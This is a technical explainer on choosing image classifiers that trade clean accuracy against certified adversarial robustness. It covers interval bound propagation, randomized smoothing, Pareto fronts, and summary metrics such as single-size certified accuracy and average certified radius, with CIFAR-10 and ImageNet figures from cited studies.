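# Choosing among models that trade clean accuracy against certified robustness: summary scores and their pitfalls

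## Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the Pareto front

An image classifier is a model, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class on a fixed list. For most classifiers, someone who can alter a picture slightly, often by less than a person would notice, can usually cause a wrong answer. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. Certified training is one response, which prepares a network so that its developers can prove, for a given picture, that no alteration below a stated size changes the answer.

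Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test pictures. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained one network design on it in many ways. Ordinary training got 91.27% of the unaltered test pictures right. Six certified training methods, at the larger of the two alteration sizes tested, got between 48% and 54% right, and the resulting networks could be proved robust on about a third of the test set. Each method also has settings that exchange some accuracy for some robustness, so a developer who tries several settings ends up with a set of models in which the most accurate is not the most robust.

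### The two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Papers also call it natural or standard accuracy.

A robustness claim must specify which changes to the input it covers. The usual choice is a ball around the input $x$, containing every $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation size and the norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every pixel value may move by up to $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows each one to shift by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which an adversary can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an $\ell_2$ size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps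 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Robustness measured in one norm is a poor guide to robustness in the other.

A model's certified radius on one test input is the perturbation size up to which a proof guarantees that its correct prediction does not change. If the prediction is wrong to begin with, the radius is zero. Certified accuracy at size $r$ is then the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least $r$:

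$$\mathrm{CA}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ R_i \ge r\,\}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y_i$ the true class of input $x_i$, $R_i$ its certified radius and $n$ the number of test inputs. Plotting $\mathrm{CA}(r)$ against $r$ gives the certified accuracy curve. The curve never rises as $r$ grows, and its value at $r = 0$ is the clean accuracy. Suppose a model gets one of five test pictures wrong and classifies the other four correctly, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Its clean accuracy is 80%, and its certified accuracy is 60% at $r = 0.3$ and 20% at $r = 0.5$.

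### Certified accuracy is not attacked accuracy

Many papers also report attacked (or empirical) accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the model's error, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

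A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD on an image of a handwritten eight for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst resulting image as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

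Attacked accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. For most networks, nobody can compute the true value, and the two limits can be very far apart. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples (adversarial training) at $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255. It reached 78.71% clean and 35.93% attacked accuracy. They could not determine whether it was robust on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, and they recorded its certified accuracy as roughly zero. A network from certified training reached 48.51% clean, 35.48% attacked and 35.28% certified accuracy.

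The adversarially trained network is no use to someone who needs a guarantee, but without the certified column it would look like the obvious choice, because its attacked accuracy is almost the same as the other network's and its clean accuracy is 30 points higher. It may still be about as robust as the attack suggests, since ten pictures are a small sample and a proof that runs out of time is not evidence of a weakness.

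### Two kinds of certificate

One way to certify a prediction is to bound the network's output directly. The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each pixel value $x$ with the interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$, then computes, layer by layer, an interval for each number inside the network. If the intervals entering a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, those leaving it have centres $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|\rho$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, IBP applies the function to both ends of each interval. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the true class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

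Mao and colleagues use a toy network whose output is $2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2. The network's output therefore also lies between 0 and 2 and is never negative.

Interval bounds take little compute, about two passes through the network according to Gowal and colleagues, but they are loose. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) works through a small network that is robust because the wrong class trails the right one by at least 0.3 everywhere in the ball. The interval calculation only shows that the wrong class leads by at most 0.6, so it fails to prove robustness.

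Training narrows this gap. The training loss is computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow, the lowest for the true class and the highest for the others, instead of the network's ordinary scores. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and lowering it pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt until the loose bound becomes tight. Keeping the intervals narrow also lowers clean accuracy. Half-widths grow with the absolute size of the weights, by a factor of 10 to 100 in most linear and convolutional layers that Müller and colleagues measured, so limiting them leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

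After training, developers usually run complete verification, a slower procedure that would decide every input given unlimited time. It first tries a tighter bound. If that fails, it splits the problem into cases by whether a given ReLU is on or off, bounds each case separately and searches for a counterexample along the way. The exact problem is NP-hard, so developers set a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed a solver ten minutes per input, then tried a less computationally demanding relaxation, and counted any input still undecided as attackable. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on computing time. The procedure also gives a yes-or-no result at one chosen perturbation size, which is why papers in this line of work report single points and not curves.

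Randomized smoothing takes another route and certifies a different object. Cohen and colleagues start from any base model $f$ and build a smoothed classifier, whose answer at $x$ is the class that $f$ returns most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If $f$ returns the top class with probability $p_A > 1/2$ under the noise, the smoothed answer cannot change within the $\ell_2$ radius

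$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. At $p_A = 0.9$ the radius is about $1.28\sigma$; at 0.99 it is about $2.33\sigma$.

The proof uses the least favourable base model that fits the known $p_A$, which is one whose two classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Under a perturbation $\delta$, this model still returns the top class with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $r$. The proof does not depend on the network's design, so smoothing works with networks far too large for interval methods.

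Since $p_A$ can't be computed exactly for a neural network, certification uses a lower confidence limit estimated from noisy copies of the input. The number of copies is the certification budget. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per input and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that with this budget no input can get a radius above about $3.8\sigma$, even if every noisy copy receives the same answer. Because smoothing gives each input its own radius, it yields a whole curve of certified accuracy against radius.

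### The settings that move a model along the trade-off

The table describes each training method in one line, with its main setting, using the notation of *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). "Interval loss" means the worst-case loss from interval bounds, and "adversarial loss" means the loss on an example that an attack found.

| Method | What training minimises | Setting | Effect of raising it |
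|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × interval loss | κ | more clean accuracy |
| CROWN-IBP | the same mixture, with tighter bounds at the output layer | κ | more clean accuracy |
| SABR | interval loss on a small box, τ times the full width, around an adversarial example | τ | more certified accuracy |
| MTL-IBP | α × interval loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss | α | more certified accuracy |
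| Smoothing with Gaussian training | ordinary loss on noisy pictures | σ | larger radii, less clean accuracy |

Müller and colleagues introduced SABR. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced MTL-IBP in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) and showed that it has the same structure as SABR. Both reduce to adversarial training when the setting is 0, which gives networks that are hard to verify, and to pure interval training when it is 1, which gives networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. Symbols vary across the original papers. Müller and colleagues write λ for the SABR ratio, Mao and colleagues write τ for the MTL-IBP weight, and De Palma and colleagues use κ to multiply the interval loss in their account of IBP, the reverse of the table.

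In three SABR models from Kaulen and colleagues, all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy falls from 59.12% to 58.12% to 54.93% as τ goes from 0.305 to 0.336 to 0.5, while certified accuracy rises from 28.68% to 31.55% to 34.96%. Other settings also changed between these models, and they affect accuracy too. Two of the MTL-IBP models have nearly equal α, 0.5 and 0.488, yet one scores 55.03% clean and 34.72% certified and the other 51.87% and 35.74%. Values of α also don't carry over from one perturbation size to another. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues list have α near 0.002.

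Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With noise level σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell to 57% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 37%. The σ = 0.25 model cannot certify any image at that radius, because its ceiling of 3.8σ is about 0.95. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 12%. The certified accuracy curves of such models cross, with low noise better at small radii and high noise better at large ones.

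### Dominance and the front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one. The Pareto front of a set of models consists of those that no other model in the set dominates.

Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched training settings to find models for several methods. Six of their CIFAR-10 models for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255 serve as an example here.

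| Model | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | IBP | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| B | MTL-IBP | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| C | SABR | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| D | MTL-IBP | 55.29 | 34.49 |
| E | SABR | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| Dominated | CROWN-IBP | 55.11 | 33.77 |

From A to E, clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls at every step, so none of the five dominates another. The CROWN-IBP model is worse than D and E on both measures. It has higher clean accuracy than A, B and C, which shows that a model can be off the front without being dominated by every model on it.

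The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy varies along the front. On a test set of 10,000 images, moving from A to B loses 8 certificates and gains 320 correct answers on clean images. Moving from C to D loses 47 certificates and gains 36 correct answers (calculated from the table).

Whether a model is on the front depends on which other models are in the set. A to E are the undominated models among eight that Kaulen and colleagues compared with earlier results for this benchmark. The MTL-IBP model of Mao and colleagues, at 54.28% clean and 35.41% certified accuracy, dominates both A and B. The model mentioned above, at 51.87% and 35.74%, also dominates A. The five models are a worked example, not a list of the best results achieved at this size.

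### Choosing a model and comparing methods

A developer deciding which of these models to deploy faces a different question from a researcher asking whether a new training method improves on existing ones, but people often confuse the two.

A developer can first rule out dominated models. Someone who cares only about the two accuracies has no reason to deploy the CROWN-IBP model in the table when D is available, however much they value robustness. A dominated model may still be preferable for other reasons, such as speed, since a smoothed classifier needs many passes through the network for each answer. The choice among A to E depends on the application. Model A has certificates on 109 more test pictures than E but gets 508 more clean ones wrong. An operator who expects deliberate tampering may accept that exchange, while one who mostly expects ordinary pictures probably will not. The method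 that produced a model and the time spent tuning it don't matter for this choice.

A training method yields a family of models as its settings vary, so a researcher's comparison of one model from each family depends heavily on which models were picked. Model E, from SABR, dominates the CROWN-IBP model in the table, but that does not show that SABR is the better method. In the same study, another CROWN-IBP model, with 61.43% clean and 28.72% certified accuracy, dominates the SABR model with 59.12% and 28.68%. The comparison also depends on how carefully each method was tuned. Mao and colleagues found that the claimed advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once they tuned the older ones with the same care.

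When Kaulen and colleagues pooled all their models at a perturbation size of 8/255, all four methods contributed to the joint front. IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two older methods, made up the end with high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP made up the end with high certified accuracy. The SABR and MTL-IBP fronts stop at 59.12% and 58.82% clean accuracy, so a developer who needs at least 60% would have to choose between IBP and CROWN-IBP.

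## Judging models at one fixed perturbation size

The simplest way to choose from a Pareto front is to fix one perturbation size in advance and take the model with the highest certified accuracy at that size. Most research on certified training does this. Mao and colleagues describe maximising certified accuracy at a given size as the goal of both earlier papers and their own.

### The case for a single size

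An operator who knows the attacker's limit can compare models by their certified accuracy at that size. Model A's certified accuracy at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 35.35%, so it will classify at least that share of the test pictures correctly whatever an attacker with that limit does. Nobody has to decide how much a large certified radius is worth compared with a small one, because each picture either has the guarantee or lacks it. Developers also can't raise the score by enlarging certificates that already reach the chosen size, as they can with the average certified radius.

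A proof of robustness at 8/255 also covers every smaller perturbation, so certified accuracy at any smaller size is at least the certified accuracy at 8/255 and at most the clean accuracy. Model A's certified accuracy at 4/255 must therefore lie between 35.35% and 50.98%.

Verification time is another reason models are judged at one size. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP models for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Verifying at several sizes would take longer, although an input proved robust at one size is also robust at every smaller size.

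### The conventional sizes

The table lists the four perturbation sizes that appear most often in work on interval-based training, all in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. For each size, the table gives the accuracies of whichever model trained by Mao and colleagues had the highest certified accuracy.

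| Dataset | Size | Steps on the 0–255 scale | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | about 76 | 93.95 | 98.56 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2 | 64.41 | 78.82 | 91.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 35.41 | 54.28 | 91.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 1 | 27.73 | 35.97 | 47.96 |

These sizes are conventions, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found no reasons for them in the literature. The paper suggests comparing a size with the distance between classes, meaning the smallest change that turns an image from one class into an image from another. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest distance in the paper's samples was 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

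No classifier can be robust on two images of different classes once the perturbation size reaches half the distance between them, because the perturbation balls around them then meet. Half the smallest such distance is 0.44 for MNIST and about 0.135 for CIFAR-10. The conventional sizes, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, are both below these limits. In a set of German traffic signs, the smallest distance was 0.07, so 8/255 is just under the limit of about 0.035. The limit can rule out sizes that are too large for a dataset, but it gives no reason to prefer one smaller size to another, such as 8/255 to 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

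### Tuning for certified accuracy alone

Mao and colleagues tuned every method to maximise certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. They tried a short list of values for each setting, such as weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the interval loss for MTL-IBP at 8/255. For SABR they mostly kept the published box size, and enlarged it in steps when many inputs seemed robust but could not be certified.

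With this objective, certified accuracy at 2/255 rose for five of the six methods and clean accuracy fell for five, compared with the results each method's inventors had published. CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60% while its certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 57.11%. SABR's clean accuracy fell from 79.24% to 77.86% while its certified accuracy rose from 62.84% to 63.61%. This pattern did not appear at 8/255, where clean accuracy rose for four of the six. Mao and colleagues had also changed the implementation, so the objective may not account for all of the difference.

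Some of the loss at 2/255 was avoidable. Kaulen and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for good values of both accuracies and found a SABR model with 80.15% clean and 64.44% certified accuracy, both higher than for the model tuned for certified accuracy alone.

Mao and colleagues varied the main setting of SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 and found that weakening the interval loss at first improved both accuracies. Past a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. If certified accuracy varies smoothly with the setting, it hardly changes near its peak, while clean accuracy is still rising. Even a perfect search for the highest certified accuracy therefore tends to select a model at the point on the front where a small loss of robustness would gain the most clean accuracy.

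Models A to E fit this description. The rule picks A, whose certified accuracy is only 0.08 points higher than B's and whose clean accuracy is 3.20 points lower. Choosing A over B therefore loses 40 points of clean accuracy for each point of certified accuracy gained. The 0.08-point lead is eight images in 10,000, and a fresh sample of test images could easily reverse it.

An obvious fix is to treat small differences as ties and break them by clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw when training the same configuration from three random seeds. With that margin, A, B and C are tied, and the rule picks C, which has 54.93% clean accuracy. With a margin of one point, D is also tied, and the rule picks D, which has 55.29%. These choices are more sensible, but they depend on the margin. A margin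 wider than the noise sets how much robustness the developer will give up for clean accuracy, a judgment the single-size rule was supposed to avoid.

### Curves that cross

The other objection concerns the size itself. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robustness against perturbation size instead of measuring it at one point. Their robustness curve gives, for each size $\epsilon$, the share of inputs that some change of at most $\epsilon$ causes the model to misclassify:

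$$R(\epsilon) = P\big(\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \ \text{and}\ f(x') \ne y\big)$$

The curve starts at the ordinary error rate and rises. One minus $R(\epsilon)$ is the true robust accuracy.

Risse and colleagues developed this idea into an argument against judging models at a single perturbation size. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness they counted from three major machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single threshold, 5 for a few, and 5 examined the range thoroughly. Three of the last five were about randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for every input anyway.

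They then measured five publicly available CIFAR-10 models at three perturbation sizes within the range that papers normally use. The table gives the error rates for the four models trained with robust methods. The fifth, trained in the ordinary way, was the worst at all three sizes. "Robust loss" is an early form of certified training, and margin regularisation is a training penalty that pushes inputs away from the decision boundary.

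| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it goes from five points ahead of robust loss at the smallest size to 19 behind at the largest. These errors were measured with attacks, so a stronger attack could raise some more than others. The networks were also small, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones.

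Certified results for larger networks also depend on the perturbation size. In the figures of Mao and colleagues, MTL-IBP beats plain IBP by 8.42 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 but by only 0.13 points at 8/255. The joint front of Kaulen and colleagues includes models from all four methods at 8/255 but only SABR and MTL-IBP models at 2/255. A researcher who reports only one size will therefore show either a large advance over IBP or almost none, depending on the size chosen.

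Risse and colleagues use a drawing to explain how crossings arise. It shows two decision boundaries, one smooth and one jagged, that both separate the same points perfectly. Half of the points lie within $\epsilon$ of the smooth boundary and the rest are more than $2\epsilon$ away. All of the points are between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ from the jagged boundary. At perturbation size $\epsilon$, the jagged classifier has no errors and the smooth one has 50% error. At $2\epsilon$, the jagged classifier misclassifies every point and the smooth one still has 50% error.

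They also prove a more general result. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower robust error at every size in the first set and the other has lower robust error at every size in the second. The construction places all the data on a line, with one class on the left and the other on the right. One classifier's boundary is near the left class and the other's is near the right class. At the sizes in question, only the left-hand points can cause errors for the first classifier and only the right-hand points for the second. The two error curves are then step functions that can be set independently, so one can place the points to make the curves cross as often as needed.

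The theorem shows that no finite list of perturbation sizes can guarantee how models rank at a size left off the list. It does not show that real networks behave this badly, because its data are constructed to produce this result. The CIFAR-10 errors are better evidence of how real networks behave.

Choosing one size can also distort training. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for models trained with margin regularisation and adversarial training on four datasets. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, where the models were trained at size 0.1, the slope changed at about 0.1. They thought this might be a sign of overfitting to the threshold, in which training moves the decision boundary just far enough for inputs to pass the test and gives little protection beyond it. They saw no such change on the other two datasets. Developers of certified models sometimes train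 at a larger size than they test at. Mao and colleagues trained their MNIST models at 0.2 for a test at 0.1, which would put any such change in slope beyond the tested size.

The choice of norm raises a similar difficulty. For a linear classifier, Göpfert and colleagues show that switching between the usual norms only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. The factor can differ between classifiers, so two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in one norm but not in another. For curved boundaries, switching norms can also change the curve's shape. In their example, every point lies at $\ell_2$ distance exactly 1 from a parabola, so the $\ell_2$ curve jumps from zero to one at a single perturbation size, while the $\ell_\infty$ curve climbs in steps.

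These problems don't matter to an operator who knows the attacker's limit, because results at other perturbation sizes don't affect which model to choose. They do undermine a general claim that one training method is more robust than another if the only evidence is a measurement at one size that nobody has justified.

### The best model at each radius

For randomized smoothing, Sun and colleagues propose replacing the average certified radius with a measure that keeps the direct meaning of certified accuracy without committing to one size. Researchers train models at several noise levels σ and report, for each radius, the highest certified accuracy that any of them reaches. This applies the single-size rule separately at every radius. Sun and colleagues note that some earlier smoothing papers already report results this way.

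The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for CAT-RS at three noise levels, as certified accuracy in per cent. CAT-RS is a smoothing method that uses different losses for easy and hard inputs. The last two rows, calculated from their figures, give the best value over the three noise levels for CAT-RS and for plain Gaussian training.

| Radius ($\ell_2$) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
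|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.25 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 1.0 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| CAT-RS, best σ | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Gaussian, best σ | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

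The envelope removes some misleading comparisons. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has a certified accuracy of 56.8% at radius 0.25, below the 57.6% of Gaussian training. But someone who cares about that radius would use σ = 0.25, where CAT-RS has 68.1% and Gaussian training has 66.7%. The two envelopes still cross because Gaussian training has 5 points more clean accuracy. Such crossings are common. Of 13 smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024 that Sun and colleagues reviewed, only three improved certified accuracy at every radius.

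The envelope row for CAT-RS combines results from three models. It lists 76.3% clean accuracy and 38.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, but no model in the table achieves both. A developer who needs radius 1.0 would deploy the model with σ = 0.5. Its clean accuracy is 62.3%, which is 14 points below the envelope, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 8.3 points below. The envelope fairly summarizes what a training method can do for someone free to choose σ, but it overstates the accuracy any one user will get.

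The Gaussian envelope also has the weakness that led to choosing model A. At radius 1.0, it selects the σ = 1.0 model, which has 23.8% certified accuracy, over the σ = 0.5 model, which has 23.7%, even though clean accuracy falls from 68.7% to 51.5%.

A classifier that chose σ separately for each input might come closer to the envelope. But the smoothing proof assumes the same noise level throughout the perturbation ball. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who changes the image may also change σ, and the formula for the radius no longer applies. Sun and colleagues note that early attempts usually broke the guarantee for this or similar reasons, and that more recent methods are sound but leave room for improvement.

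Reporting habits in 2025 and 2026 still differ with the type of certificate. Sun and colleagues list eleven radii for each noise level on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues, train separate models for 2/255 and 8/255 and report each model's certified accuracy only at the size it was trained for, so their figures at the two sizes come from different models. Mao and colleagues' best model for 8/255 has 54.28% clean accuracy, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 cannot exceed that, while their model for 2/255 reaches 64.41%.

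Mao and colleagues also quote results for an adaptive form of smoothing at both $\ell_\infty$ sizes, with a row for each noise level. Certified accuracy is highest at noise level 0.5 for 2/255 (51.98%) and at 1.5 for 8/255 (14.57%). The rows also include clean accuracy, which is 65.47% for the first model and 39.86% for the second. At 8/255, reducing the noise level from 1.5 to 1.0 lowers certified accuracy by half a point and raises clean accuracy by ten points.

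## Averaging robustness over perturbation sizes

The single-size rule suits an operator who knows the largest perturbation an attacker can make, but that limit is often unknown. Many researchers therefore score robustness at every perturbation size and average the scores.

### An attacker of unknown strength

An operator who cannot name the attacker's limit may still have a view about which limits are likely. That view can be written as a probability density $p(r)$ over perturbation sizes. Since $\mathrm{CA}(r)$ is the share of test pictures with a guaranteed correct answer against an attacker of size $r$, the share the operator should expect is

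$$\int_0^\infty \mathrm{CA}(r)\,p(r)\,dr .$$

The single-size rule is the special case that puts all the probability on one perturbation size. Any other belief about the attacker spreads the probability over several sizes, and the score becomes an average over them. If a model has high certified accuracy at one size but almost none at larger sizes, the larger sizes lower its average.

The argument also applies to accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, argues that evaluation should be based on the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. Risse and colleagues reached the same view after seeing the ranking of models change with the perturbation size tested. When the curves cross, though, they don't give a single ranking, and a developer still has to choose one model.

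### The average certified radius as an area

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced the average certified radius (ACR) in *MACER*. MACER trains smoothed classifiers by directly enlarging their certified radii, without attacking the network during training. Its loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for each correctly classified image whose radius falls short of a target.

Zhai and colleagues noted that two models are hard to compare unless one has the higher certified accuracy at every radius. This was true of their own CIFAR-10 results at noise level σ = 0.25. MACER had higher certified accuracy than SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples, at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but lower at 0.75 (43% against 47%). ACR combines the results across radii into a single number, which was 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv.

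The definition is a plain mean over the test set,

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i ,$$

where, as before, $R_i$ is zero for a misclassified input. Zhai and colleagues remark that this mean equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. The proof is short. First, a radius is the length of the interval from 0 to $R_i$, so it can be written as an integral that counts 1 for every size up to $R_i$ and 0 beyond it:

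$$R_i = \int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[R_i \ge r]\,dr .$$

Next, put this into the mean. The sum has finitely many terms, so it can move inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[R_i \ge r]\,dr .$$

For any $r$ above zero, a misclassified picture fails the test $R_i \ge r$, because its radius is zero. The quantity inside the integral is then the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and certifies at size $r$, which is $\mathrm{CA}(r)$. The two can differ only at $r = 0$, and a single point has no area. Hence

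$$\mathrm{ACR} = \int_0^\infty \mathrm{CA}(r)\,dr .$$

The five-picture model described earlier, with one error and certified radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, is a simple check. Its mean radius is 1.9/5 = 0.38. Its curve has height 0.8 up to radius 0.2, then 0.6 up to 0.4, then 0.2 up to 0.9, so the area under it is 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.38.

ACR soon became the usual main metric for randomized smoothing. Of the 13 smoothing papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed, ten customised their models and claimed the best results to date. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

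### What the area counts

ACR weights every unit of radius equally. Extending a certificate from 2.0 to 2.1 adds as much as extending one from 0 to 0.1, although the second may be the difference between some protection and none.

If the attacker's perturbation size is uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum $M$, and no model under comparison has a certified radius larger than $M$, then the expected share above equals $\mathrm{ACR}/M$. Changing $M$ rescales every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

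Clean accuracy enters ACR only as the height at which the curve starts. It limits the area because the curve never rises, and ACR also equals clean accuracy times the mean radius of the correctly classified pictures. But a correct answer raises ACR only through its certified radius. If the five-picture model learns to classify its fifth picture with a certified radius of 0.01, clean accuracy goes from 80% to 100%, while ACR goes from 0.380 to 0.382. Extending the 0.9 certificate to 0.91 would raise ACR by the same amount.

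Zhai and colleagues also used ACR to choose their baselines, taking the model with the highest ACR at each noise level from the hundreds released with SmoothAdv. At σ = 0.5 that model had 50% clean accuracy and an ACR of 0.709. Sun and colleagues report a SmoothAdv model at the same noise level with 65.3% clean accuracy and an ACR of 0.684. The two studies may have tested in slightly different ways, but choosing by ACR evidently favours a model that gives up about 15 points of clean accuracy for a 4% gain in ACR.

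### Capping the radius

*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) adapts ACR to deterministic $\ell_\infty$ certificates from interval bounds. It sets a maximum perturbation size $\epsilon_{\max}$, described as a perceptual limit, and assigns that radius to any input the bounds certify at that size. For other correctly classified inputs, the radius is the size at which the bounds stop certifying the prediction. The bounds loosen steadily as the size grows, so a standard root-finding routine can locate this point, usually in two to four iterations.

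Nurlanov and colleagues then divide the mean radius by $\epsilon_{\max}$. By the same area argument, this normalised ACR is the average height of the certified accuracy curve between 0 and $\epsilon_{\max}$, so it is a percentage between the certified accuracy at $\epsilon_{\max}$ and the clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at 75% clean accuracy, their method reached a normalised ACR of 18%, against 9% for a well-tuned form of IBP. They also combine normalised ACR and clean accuracy into a single number, the ART score.

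The cap removes credit for protection against changes that anyone would notice. It also requires choosing a perturbation size again, but the choice matters less than with a single fixed size, because a model that certifies an image at three quarters of the cap still gets three quarters of the credit.

The usual published results are not enough to calculate this score. For models A to E, Kaulen and colleagues give two points on each curve, at 0 and at 8/255. With the cap at 8/255, those two accuracies are only upper and lower limits on the score, which for model E could be anywhere from 34.26% to 56.06%. Averaging the two accuracies, as if every curve were a straight line, puts E first with 45.2% and A last with 43.2%, but real curves need not be straight. Finding the true score would require complete verification at many sizes. Nurlanov and colleagues avoided that computation by using interval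 bounds alone for every model, including networks trained with SABR and CROWN-IBP. This puts SABR at a disadvantage, since its networks are intended for tighter verification.

### Averages built for attacks

Other researchers have averaged attacked accuracy over perturbation sizes. Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so comparing such a score with ACR favours the model that was attacked.

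| Measure | What it averages | Range of sizes | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | certified accuracy | all | certificates (smoothing) |
| Capped, normalised ACR | certified accuracy | 0 to a fixed cap | certificates (interval bounds) |
| Accuracy-robustness area | attacked accuracy above chance | until accuracy falls to chance | attacks |
| Expected Viable Performance | attacked accuracy | until accuracy falls below a threshold | attacks |
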